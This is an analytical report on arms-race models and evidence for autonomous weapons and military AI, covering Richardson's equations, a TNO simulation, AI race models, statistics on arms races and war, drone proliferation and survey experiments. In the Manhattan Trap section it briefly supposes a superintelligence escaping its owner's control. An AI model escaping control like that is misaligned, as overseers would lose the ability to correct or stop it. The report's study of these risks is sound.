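The arsenals stop growing when cost exactly offsets reaction and grievance on both sides. Setting both speeds to zero and solving for *x* gives (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*). If grievances are positive, the two states can settle at this level only if *ab*, the product of the cost coefficients, is larger than *kl*, the product of the reaction coefficients. Otherwise each increase provokes a response too large for costs to offset, and both arsenals grow without limit.

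The table shows what happens to two identical states when *a* and *b* are both 1.

| Reaction (*k* and *l*) | Grievance (*g* and *h*) | Where each arsenal settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 10 | Nowhere: it keeps growing |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |

With a grievance of 10 and no reaction, each state would settle at 10 units. A reaction of 0.5 raises that level to 20, and a reaction of 0.8 raises it to 50. At 1.1, both arsenals keep growing. If both states start with nothing and time is measured in years, each has about 172 units after ten years, 639 after twenty and 1,909 after thirty.

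Because the condition depends on the product of the two reactions, one nervous state is not enough to cause a runaway race. If A reacts with a strength of 2 but B with only 0.3, the product is 0.6 and the arsenals settle at 75 for A and 32.5 for B. In the model, a one-off cut may also achieve little. If the two states in the first row of the table halved their arsenals to 10 each and nothing else changed, both would climb back to 20. A lasting agreement would have to change how strongly they react, what they resent or what arming costs them.

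### Equal arsenals without a spiral

In the last row of the table, neither state reacts to the other, yet each ends up with 20 units, as in the first row. Two neighbours with matching fleets of armed drones may therefore be in a spiral, or they may have similar but independent reasons to buy drones.

The growth of the arsenals does not settle the question either. Two states could ignore each other, have grievances of 10 and feel costs half as strongly as the states in the first row, so that *a* and *b* are 0.5. If both pairs start from the same point, they will have the same arsenals in every year.

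The difference appears when only one side changes course. If B cut its arsenal from 20 to 10 and kept it there, state A in the first row would cut its own to 15, whereas state A in the last row would stay at 20. If B disarmed completely, the first would cut to 10 and the second would still have 20. These examples put numbers on the first and third tests for a spiral. States rarely disarm unilaterally to test a rival's response, so researchers usually have to look for sudden changes that one side made for unrelated reasons.

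Even a reliable estimate of *k* would not show whether a state is acting out of fear, because a greedy state that reacted to its neighbour in the same way would have the same *k*.

### A simulated race between a hegemon and a rising nation

In Richardson's model, states consider the number of weapons but not their quality. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) adds quality, budgets and personnel. Wilmes and van Waas, who both worked at TNO, a Dutch research institute with a defence unit, started from a 1984 computer version of Richardson's equations that represented the American and Soviet nuclear build-ups. Wilmes had developed the simulation for a master's thesis, and *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023) gives the ranges from which the computer drew its starting values.

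| | Hegemon | Rising nation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting GDP | $2–20 trillion | $0.8–2 trillion |
| Annual growth | 1–7% | 5–10% |
| Autonomous systems at the start | 1,000–5,000 | 100–1,500 |
| Basic number of operators per system | 0.5–10 | 0.01–2 |
| Years of training | 1–5 | 1–2 |

The last two rows represent ethics. Wilmes and van Waas assumed that the hegemon has stricter standards and therefore assigns more people to each machine and trains them for longer.

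Each state estimates how many autonomous systems its rival has, and may be wrong by about 25 per cent in either direction. It then multiplies the estimate by the margin of superiority it wants and orders enough systems to reach that number. If the money runs out, it raises its defence budget. The rival eventually notices the new systems and does the same calculation, which creates a feedback loop. Technology creates a second loop, because when one side's systems become more autonomous or sophisticated, the other wants a larger margin and orders more.

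Wilmes and van Waas defined an arms race by three conditions that Caspary proposed in 1967 in response to Richardson's work: the states feel militarily insecure, arming burdens their economies, and they have grievances. These correspond closely to Richardson's reaction, cost and grievance terms. The simulation, however, classified a run as an arms race if either state's defence spending rose by more than 50 per cent within five years, which measures only the burden. Wilmes interpreted quick reactions as a sign of grievances, but a state that was only frightened would also react quickly.

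The simulation ran 5,000 times, covering 30 years each time. The paper's results show arms races in around 40 per cent of runs, although its abstract claims that most runs lead to them. In about 79 per cent of these races, both states increased their spending sharply. The hegemon did so alone in about 9 per cent and the rising nation in about 13 per cent.

Many of the races were implausible. In two-thirds of them, according to the thesis, at least one state spent more than 46 per cent of its GDP on defence. Only about one run in eight was therefore a race with less extreme spending. Wilmes kept the extreme runs because the aim was to find the conditions that lead to races rather than to forecast budgets. The 40 per cent figure is not an estimate of how likely a real race is, since it would change if the computer drew values from different ranges.

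Races were more common when both states reacted quickly, when the rising nation began with weak forces and when its AI improved fast. They intensified when the rising nation's systems approached or overtook the hegemon's in quality, because the hegemon then bought heavily to protect its lead. Races generally did not occur when the states reacted slowly, the rising nation could not build good systems, and its systems needed many people to run them.

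Wilmes and van Waas built the reaction between states into their model, so its results don't show that real states react to each other. They also assumed that both states want superiority, which a state seeking security need not want. The simulation therefore provides no evidence on the first or second test. It shows what to expect if states do behave this way, including that longer delays before responding make arms races less frequent.

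### Capping autonomy or blocking the rival

Wilmes and van Waas then tried two ways of influencing the outcome. One was a mutual limit on autonomy, based on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. The scale runs from a person making every decision without the computer's help to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the person. They set the limit at level five, where the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if a person approves. A weapon that needs this approval for each attack is not autonomous, so the limit amounts to both sides obeying a ban on autonomous weapons.

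The hegemon's other approach was to block the rising nation's progress. It could restrict the rival's supply of chips and sensors, lure away its scientists, or spread stories about "killer robots" to turn the rival's public against funding them. Wilmes and van Waas also mention targeting leading scientists, and cite the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as a real example.

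A state wins a run if it has the more effective fleet after 30 years, judged by both the number of systems and their quality.

| Policy | Runs that end in a race | Races the hegemon wins | Other runs the hegemon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% |
| Both accept the cap | 29% | 12% | 49% |
| Hegemon blocks the rival | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Both block each other | 0% | – | 97% |

Wilmes and van Waas consider the cap undesirable for the hegemon and possibly counterproductive. A state with better systems has less reason to have more of them, so when the cap stops both sides from competing on quality, they compete on numbers. The hegemon then loses a larger share of the races.

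The cap looks better in their own figures for all runs, including those that did not end in a race. The hegemon came out ahead in about 40 per cent of these without a cap and about 38 per cent with one, because the cap made races less common even though the hegemon lost a larger share of them. In the thesis, a cap that applied from the start reduced the share of runs with a race to 24 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if it began halfway through and 32 per cent if it began only when one state had passed level five. With the early cap, the hegemon came out ahead slightly more often overall than with no cap. A hegemon that wanted only security would have good reason to accept such a limit, although the simulation assumes that nobody cheats.

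Blocking succeeds largely because of how the model works. In the model, a race is a jump in spending, and blocking takes away the rival's money. Restricting only the rival's technology left 35 per cent of runs in the thesis ending in races, compared with 14 per cent when only its funding was restricted. Blocking attempts in the model also always succeed, cost nothing and cause no resentment. In reality, a government whose scientists had been killed would have a new grievance and more reason to fear the country responsible. In Richardson's equations, *h* and *l* would both rise, and the arsenals would settle at a higher level or not settle at all.

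The model also treats human control only as an expense. Operators and their training use up money that could buy more machines, but they never prevent a mistake or improve a decision, so the hegemon tends to lose when it insists on many operators. Wilmes and van Waas suggest that such a state might be wise to reconsider its standards. That advice would follow only if people contributed nothing to how well the weapons work, and Scharre, for one, thought otherwise.

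The simulation leaves out diplomacy, trade, alliances, other countries and war. Economic growth and AI progress continue at a set pace, whatever the two states do. Wilmes and van Waas also did not examine whether it matters if the systems are suited to attack or defence, so the model cannot distinguish Jervis's doubly dangerous world from his doubly stable one.

### Trading safety for speed

In the TNO simulation, states compete by buying more, but states can also compete by testing less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per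 cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care which team succeeds when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

The most surprising result is that the risk of disaster can be zero when neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If two such teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, each expects to win half the time. Reducing safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point. But it would also add a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team was going to win anyway, which cancels out the gain. Both teams therefore choose full safety.

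If each team learns its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team knows it will probably lose, so it has little to gain from being careful and takes fewer precautions. In this example, each team's best choice is to set its safety at half its capability. The more capable team wins and has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leading team's choice of safety depends on the gap between them. A team that leads by 1 or more can keep full safety and still win, but one that leads by only 0.25 must reduce its safety to 0.25 to be sure of winning. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

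The order can change when enmity is lower and capability matters less. The formulas give these risks for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in both rows, but full information can be better or worse than partial information. In this model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, and adding teams usually increases it.

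In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) applied a similar model to states racing to develop a dangerous new military technology. They varied how decisive the race was, meaning how much a small lead in performance improved the chance of victory. More decisive races were usually more dangerous. States that learned they were far ahead of or behind a rival competed less, while those that learned they were close cut safety drastically. Overall, full information was less risky than partial information unless the race was highly decisive.

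Another model suggests that secrecy can be dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. They found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams make a single choice. When a race goes on for years, each side must keep checking that the other is holding back. Knowing that a rival has kept its word can therefore support restraint, even if knowing its strength can encourage recklessness. For autonomous weapons, finding out whether a rival's drones need human approval would be safer than finding out how well they fight.

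The model's tradeoff between safety and speed applies fairly well to weapons, because an army can field a drone sooner if it tests it less. The assumption of a single prize does not apply, because several states can own autonomous drones at once, and a state that gets them second can still use them. Losing the race therefore does less harm, which has the same effect in the model as lower enmity. The assumption that a disaster harms every competitor holds only in some cases. A drone that mistakenly attacks its own side mainly harms its owner. The model fits better if the accident could start a war, as in Altmann and Sauer's scenario of two swarms reacting to each other, or if the technology threatens a rival's nuclear forces.

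### When a lead makes the race safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that may deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. It finds that whether a clear lead is safer than a close race depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far apart their capabilities are. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a clear lead keeps the shared risk down. When the rivals are very hostile and the weaker state is not far behind, it cuts corners in the hope of overtaking the leader, and the risk falls if it catches up.

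A calculation with invented numbers shows why a state just behind the leader may be the most tempted to take risks. It uses the same scoring as Armstrong and colleagues and sets enmity at 0.6, so a rival's success is worth 0.4. Cutting corners improves the chance of winning but adds a 20 per cent risk of disaster.

| Position | Chance of winning: careful | Chance of winning: cutting corners, if no disaster | Payoff: careful | Payoff: cutting corners |
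|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Just behind | 10% | 50% | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Level | 50% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Only the state just behind does better by cutting corners. The state far behind gains too little from it to justify the danger, and the state that is level already has a good chance of winning safely. If enmity fell to 0.3, the state just behind would also do better by being careful, with a payoff of 0.73 compared with 0.68 for cutting corners.

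This behaviour has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment involved individuals in an artificial game, so it is only weak evidence about governments.

Stafford and colleagues found another complication, which they call risk compensation. If states have been avoiding the most dangerous version of a technology, making it safer may persuade them to use it. Suppose neither of two states will field a drone swarm that has a 10 per cent chance of starting an accidental war. Engineers then reduce the chance to 4 per cent, and one state decides this is acceptable and fields the swarm. The swarm is safer, but the risk both states face has risen from zero to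 4 per cent, so better testing is no substitute for a limit on use.

This model carries over to weapons more easily than the one by Armstrong and colleagues, because its competitors are states that choose when to deploy. It also implies that export controls and sabotage, which work well in the TNO simulation, could reduce safety by keeping a hostile rival just behind the leader, where gambling is most attractive.

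### A race that both sides would rather avoid

In all these models the rivals compete, but two rivals might instead agree not to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) made this case about artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Some Americans had called for a crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build one before China did.

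Katzke and Futerman assumed, as the case for such a programme must, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argued that these assumptions make racing disastrous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres before the project was finished. An AI strong enough to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. Even if its owner kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country.

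They concluded that the situation is a trust dilemma, another name for a game with the structure of the stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is the chance that B holds back, A earns an average of 10*p* by holding back and 1 + *p* by racing. Holding back is better for A whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent, compared with two-thirds in the original stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

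Another, less encouraging example in their paper involves a US government that is close to building a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. The government also believes that, if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. It would stop only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build one.

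The two thresholds differ so much because the example leaves out the dangers of war and of concentrated power at home. If the government put the total danger of racing at 60 per cent, it would need to be only 40 per cent sure that China would cooperate. The argument depends on how dangerous leaders think racing is, and a government that is confident in its engineers may not see a trust dilemma.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, but objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, a government cannot treat *p* as fixed, because its own programme lowers it. Research programmes would then drive an arms race in the same way that fleets do in the spiral model.

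Autonomous weapons fit the argument less well. Nobody expects a fleet of small drones to give its owner permanent dominance or to escape and threaten humanity, so a government gains less by avoiding a race and needs more confidence before it holds back. Katzke and Futerman also relied on rivals being able to see the enormous data centres a superintelligence project would need, but nobody can see whether a drone's software chooses its own targets. They suggested that autonomous military drones might need separate agreements.

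Drones are also useful against enemies other than the rival. Suppose each state in the original stag hunt is also fighting insurgents, and drones are worth an extra 1.5 in that war. Building alone now earns 4.5 instead of 3, and mutual building earns 3.5 instead of 2. Restraint still earns 4 if the rival also holds back and nothing if the rival builds. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would be better off if neither built drones, but each will build them even if it is certain the other will not.

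## Statistics on arms races, drone purchases and military AI spending

If arms races leave both sides less safe, disputes between states that have been racing should become wars more often than other disputes. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace reported that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. Later researchers found faults in his method, and the difference shrank when they recounted.

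These counts cover armies, warships and other conventional forces. For newer weapons, researchers have studied which countries buy armed drones and, in much less detail, how much the United States spends on military AI.

### Arms races and war

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes Wallace's demanding definition of an arms race. Two or more states must be increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of competition between them rather than for domestic reasons. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other.

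Wallace estimated how fast each state's military spending was growing before a dispute and multiplied the two rates together. The result was supposed to be high only if both sides were arming quickly. But growth of 50 per cent on one side and 2 per cent on the other gives the same result as growth of 10 per cent on both, so he may have counted some one-sided build-ups as arms races.

Miller (2025), who reviewed the debate for students of international relations, describes other problems. Wallace never published his index, and critics could not reproduce it. Most of his supporting evidence came from the two world wars, which he split into separate pairs of states. Split this way, a single war with three countries on one side and four on the other can count as 12 cases. One of his cases was the Soviet Union against Japan in 1945, years after the world war began.

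Paul Diehl tried to replicate Wallace's findings in 1983, using serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Sample tried to settle the disagreement by testing several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. The table shows one of Sample's results beside those of Wallace and Diehl. It also includes Miller's count, which uses newer data on confrontations between rival states and treats a confrontation as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people.

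| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars | Wars that followed an arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 23 of 26 (88%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

Miller gives Diehl's counts as 3 of 13 and 9 of 73, but the percentages that Diehl published match the numbers in the table.

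Diehl saw no apparent link between arms races and war, while Sample found a clear one. The rate of war after an arms race is almost the same in both counts, and much of the disagreement comes from the number of cases. In Sample's data, 31 of 257 disputes became wars, or about 12 per cent. If arms races made no difference, about 6 of the 53 disputes that followed one should have become wars, but 14 did. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in 10,000. In Diehl's data, the same calculation gives about 2 expected wars and 3 actual ones, a difference that could easily be a coincidence.

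This calculation treats every dispute as a separate event, which is wrong for pairs of states in the same world war. Sample therefore removed the controversial world-war cases, and the results hardly changed. The link was positive and statistically significant with every measure and every list of disputes. Miller's count also suggests a positive link, but Miller is still revising its measure of build-ups and warns against using that measure uncritically.

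Even so, arms races are a poor predictor of war. In Sample's count, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without a war, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them. In Miller's count, nine in ten wars had no arms race before them.

### Rivals that expect to fight

A study that looks only at disputes leaves out every arms race that prevented one. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and another 100 do not. Racing makes governments cautious, so only 10 of the racing pairs have a dispute and 3 go to war. Of the other pairs, 50 have a dispute and 5 go to war. The study would find that 30 per cent of disputes between racing pairs became wars, compared with 10 per cent of disputes between the others. Racing would look dangerous, although the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

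Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races first, whether or not a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, meaning pairs of states that see each other as threatening competitors. Rivals that raced were more likely to have disputes and to go to war, so the arms races did not seem to deter conflict.

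A second selection problem is harder to solve. Governments that expect a war buy weapons for it, and they may then fight for the reasons that made them expect it. The invented figures below show how this could create a strong correlation between arms races and war even if arms races had no effect on the risk of war.

| | Pairs that race | Wars among them | Pairs that do not race | Wars among them |
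|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect war | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Do not expect war | 20 | 1 | 140 | 7 |
| All pairs | 50 | 16 (32%) | 150 | 12 (8%) |

Half of the pairs that expect war end up fighting, compared with 5 per cent of those that do not, and racing changes neither rate. Pairs that race are still four times as likely to fight as pairs that do not, because most racing pairs expected war to begin with. This fourfold difference is larger than the one Sample found.

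The war between Ethiopia and Eritrea began in 1998, and Miller notes that the mutual build-up for it arguably started in 1996. These dates don't show whether the build-up helped to cause the war. It may have done so if each government was only guarding against the other, but if they were already preparing to fight, the build-up was a symptom of their hostility.

Gibler and his co-authors tried to allow for existing hostility by comparing rivals only with other rivals, who are more alike than states in general. For the same reason, they used a statistical model that separates what leads rivals into a dispute from what turns a dispute into a war. Arms races were still associated with both disputes and their escalation to war. This makes it less likely that hostility explains the whole link, but some rivals are much more hostile than others, and datasets rarely capture a government's private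 expectation of war.

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by calling for better theories of how arms races and war are connected. They wanted researchers to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if hostility caused both, as in the invented figures. Miller favours an indirect link, which the political scientist John Vasquez called "steps to war". On this view, territorial disputes are often the underlying cause, and arming then deepens mistrust, strengthens hardliners at home and closes off peaceful solutions.

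A steps-to-war process would harm both sides, so it would meet the fourth test for a spiral, but it might not meet the second, because the states may have started arming to win territory. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* questions whether a sense of threat is enough to explain arms races. Arms races are expensive, so two states that feel threatened should prefer to settle their disagreement first. The study treats racing as a way for uncertain rivals to reveal information to each other, and finds that races are most likely when the rivals have something important to fight over. Such rivals do not fit the purest form of the security dilemma.

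Parallel growth does not prove that rivals are reacting to each other, as Richardson's equations showed. Nioutsikos points out that researchers often use the existence of a rivalry as a proxy for the motives that turn a mutual build-up into an arms race. But greedy states also have rivals, so a rivalry alone does not show what motivates a state. Nioutsikos proposes using statistics only to find periods when both rivals were building up, and then studying each period in detail for signs of their motives.

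### Who acquires armed drones

Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann. Two statistical studies by members of the same group examine why only some countries wanted drones.

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones, including unarmed ones. They found that both having a use for drones and having the means to get them matter. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated models.

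Democracies and autocracies were also more likely than countries with mixed political systems to develop armed drone programmes. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that they have different reasons. For instance, democratic leaders may want to avoid casualties, while autocrats may distrust their own officers.

The later study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), covers only armed drones and follows countries from 1994 to 2019. Security threats such as terrorism again explained only part of why countries obtained them. Whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference up to 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely to obtain armed drones. Horowitz and colleagues attribute this change to China's entry into the export market.

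Sales figures support this explanation. Of the 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, 11 bought them from China, while the United States exported them to only one country in the same period. This suggests that a country may buy drones in a particular year because someone has started selling them, even if the threats it faces have not changed. The figures do not show how many of the 11 would have gone without drones if China had refused, since some might have found another seller.

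This makes reactions between rivals difficult to detect. Suppose two neighbours buy Chinese drones within a year. The second may have been frightened by the first, or both may have wanted drones for a decade and bought them as soon as they could. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare countries whose rivals had just bought drones with similar countries whose rivals had not, and make sure both groups could buy from the same sellers. The main findings of the two studies concern threats, political systems, technology and supply, and do not establish that a rival's purchase makes a country more likely to buy.

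Of these findings, the one on territorial disputes comes closest to showing a security dilemma, since a country in such a dispute has a neighbour to worry about. But the country may want drones to defend its territory or to take someone else's, and the statistics do not separate these motives.

A spiral is a less likely explanation when governments want drones to fight terrorism. A government that wants drones to attack insurgents would still want them if every neighbouring state disarmed, so this motive fails the third test. Many governments have used armed drones in this way. Horowitz and colleagues mention Turkey's strikes on the Kurdistan Workers' Party, Nigeria's on Boko Haram and Iraq's on Islamic State, as well as thousands of American strikes, many of them on groups such as al-Qaeda. Azerbaijan's use of drones against Armenia in 2020 is closer to what the theory describes, because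 it was part of a war between neighbouring states.

*Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count of 220 Chinese drones delivered to 16 countries over about a decade. Horowitz says in the article that these deliveries prompted other nations to improve their own capabilities. Japan, South Korea and Belarus were developing drone technology, while Serbia and Pakistan planned to use their purchases from China to start their own programmes.

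Countries may have these programmes because they fear a rival, but they may also want to export drones or avoid depending on a foreign supplier. The deliveries averaged about 14 drones per country, enough to hunt insurgents or watch a border but far too few for the swarms that worried Altmann and Sauer.

### How far drones can stand in for autonomous weapons

Drone purchases are a convenient substitute for data on autonomous weapons because researchers can count the countries that own armed drones more easily than those whose drones select their own targets. The substitute is also reasonable in some ways, since a country with armed drones already has the airframes, munitions and trained crews that an autonomous version would need. If Altmann and Sauer are right that the remaining step may be a change of software, drone ownership shows roughly which countries could take it.

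Drone purchases are limited evidence of which countries want autonomous weapons. In October 2025 Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that even the tens of thousands of drones at the front in Ukraine were still mostly under remote control. The countries in the statistical studies bought their drones by 2019, and many needed them to fight insurgents who had little ability to jam a radio link, which remotely piloted drones do well. Autonomy is more useful against an enemy that can cut the link or attack too quickly for people to respond, and that enemy is more likely to be another state.

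The drone studies may therefore understate how much rivalry contributes to the demand for autonomous weapons and overstate the importance of terrorism. The findings on supply probably carry over better, because a country that can buy autonomy from an exporter, or as an upgrade to drones it already owns, does not need an advanced technology industry.

### Is military AI spending high enough for an arms race?

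Talk of an AI arms race began well before there was much spending to measure. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race would be virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official who wanted the United States to invest more, said there might be an AI arms race but his country was not yet in it. By 2020 the US Air Force's chief buyer, Will Roper, had warned about falling behind in a "digital arms race" with China.

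Scharre checked these claims against Wallace's definition in 2021. He thought the United States and China arguably met some of its conditions, since they had roughly comparable capabilities and each shaped its defence policy with the other in mind. They did not meet its condition on spending growth. Wallace put the normal growth of military budgets at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about 14 years at 5 per cent annual growth, about seven years at 10 per cent and about three years at 25 per cent.

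Bloomberg Government, a research service, estimated that the United States spent 5 billion dollars on AI-related military research and development in fiscal 2020. That was about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of more than 700 billion dollars. Scharre concluded that this was far too little for an arms race. Including private investment would make the total much larger, but most private investment does not go into weapons.

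AI's share of the Pentagon's budget in a single year shows how little AI could have contributed to the growth of the whole budget, though not how fast AI spending is growing. For AI alone to raise the budget's growth from 5 to 10 per cent, the Pentagon would have had to spend another 35 billion dollars on it within a year, eight times as much as before.

Wallace's threshold, however, applies to total military spending, and a race can take place in one kind of weapon. Scharre's own examples include the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. If the threshold were applied to AI spending alone, a new programme could easily exceed it, since a budget that rises from 1 million dollars to 2 million has grown by 100 per cent. A sensible test would require both that spending on a weapon is growing abnormally fast and that it has become a substantial part of military spending.

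The threshold also varies between studies. In the TNO simulation it works out at about 8.4 per cent a year, and either state could cross it alone, while Wallace required fast growth on both sides. By Wallace's standard, American figures alone could rule out an arms race with China if they showed no abnormal growth, but confirming one would also require figures for Chinese spending.

In October 2025 Scharre still did not consider the contest with China an arms race. The summary of his interview with Rodriguez calls it an "adoption competition" and puts AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. If AI's share rose from 0.7 to 1 per cent over five years, AI spending grew about 7 per cent a year faster than the budget as a whole. But "roughly 1 per cent" could mean anything from 0.75 to 1.25, so the difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 per cent a year. The two estimates may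 also count different things, since AI is part of many larger programmes.

On these figures, AI was still a small part of American military spending in late 2025, and Scharre's verdict held, though it might no longer hold after a large new programme. If a military spends 1 per cent of its budget on AI, a sixfold increase within a year would raise growth in its total spending from a normal 5 per cent to the 10 per cent that Wallace associated with arms races. The verdict also covers AI in general, from logistics software to intelligence analysis, so spending on autonomous weapons could grow much faster without noticeably changing the total.

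Scharre uses the term "adoption competition" to mean that armed forces compete to make good use of technology that many of them can get. He told Rodriguez that in most military revolutions, such as those involving tanks and aeroplanes, working out how to use a technology mattered more than having it first or having the best version. Armies have to change their training, organisation and the way commanders give orders, and he expects the largest changes to take decades.

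A competition of this kind can still produce a security dilemma, and Scharre still fears what he calls an arms race in speed. Budgets are a poor measure of such a race. If a state responds to a rival by buying 1,000 more drones, there is a record of the purchase, but it could instead let its existing drones choose their own targets and spend almost nothing. So although low spending is good evidence against an arms race in Wallace's sense, it does little to rule out a spiral in which governments give up human control.

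## Survey experiments, wargames and simulated crises

Spending and sales figures show what governments bought but seldom why. Experiments can provide better evidence of motive. A researcher can randomly assign people to two groups, tell only one group that a rival is developing autonomous weapons, and compare the groups' support for such weapons. The news about the rival is then the most likely cause of any large difference.

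Survey experiments like this examine whether a rival's programme makes people want to build weapons too. Most wargames and simulated crises examine whether weapons that both sides already have make a crisis escalate. Either effect can occur without the other. A country could buy armed drones to fight insurgents and later end up in an unintended war with its neighbour because of them, or buy them out of fear of the neighbour and never face a crisis. The surveys are therefore relevant to the first three tests for a spiral, and the games mostly to the fourth, which is whether both sides end up less safe.

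### Public support when a rival is building

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about fully autonomous weapons. Most respondents, including most military personnel, opposed them, as Carpenter recounts in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Horowitz then published an experiment that tested how firm this opposition was. Some respondents answered without extra information. Others first read about the weapons' possible advantages, such as protecting American troops. Some read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others read that they were not.

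Horowitz (2016) reports in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that respondents given no extra information leaned against autonomous weapons, much as Carpenter's had. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. News of a rival's programme appears to have the same effect. Horowitz said in a lecture that people's moral qualms "go away" when adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, The Colgate Maroon-News). His experiment used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country.

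Carpenter and Horowitz were arguing about the Martens Clause, a principle in the laws of war that appeals to the public conscience. Carpenter objected that Horowitz had primed his respondents, and Horowitz conceded that none of them had read that the weapons were worse than the alternatives. Priming is a problem when measuring what the public thinks unprompted, but a test of the security dilemma needs it, because the theory predicts that news about a rival will change people's minds.

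Leaders' influence on public opinion could also explain the result. Horowitz notes that most people know little about autonomous weapons and take their views from what leaders tell them. An official who wants a weapon for the jobs or prestige it would bring can therefore win support by pointing to a rival. The experiment shows that this argument persuades the public, but it doesn't show whether officials believe it themselves.

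A later poll gives an idea of how many people it persuades. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, with a nonprofit called the Special Competitive Studies Project. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, give these results:

| Should the United States develop AI-enabled weapons? | Support | Oppose |
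|---|---|---|
| No mention of other countries' programmes | 39% | 48% |
| If other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% |

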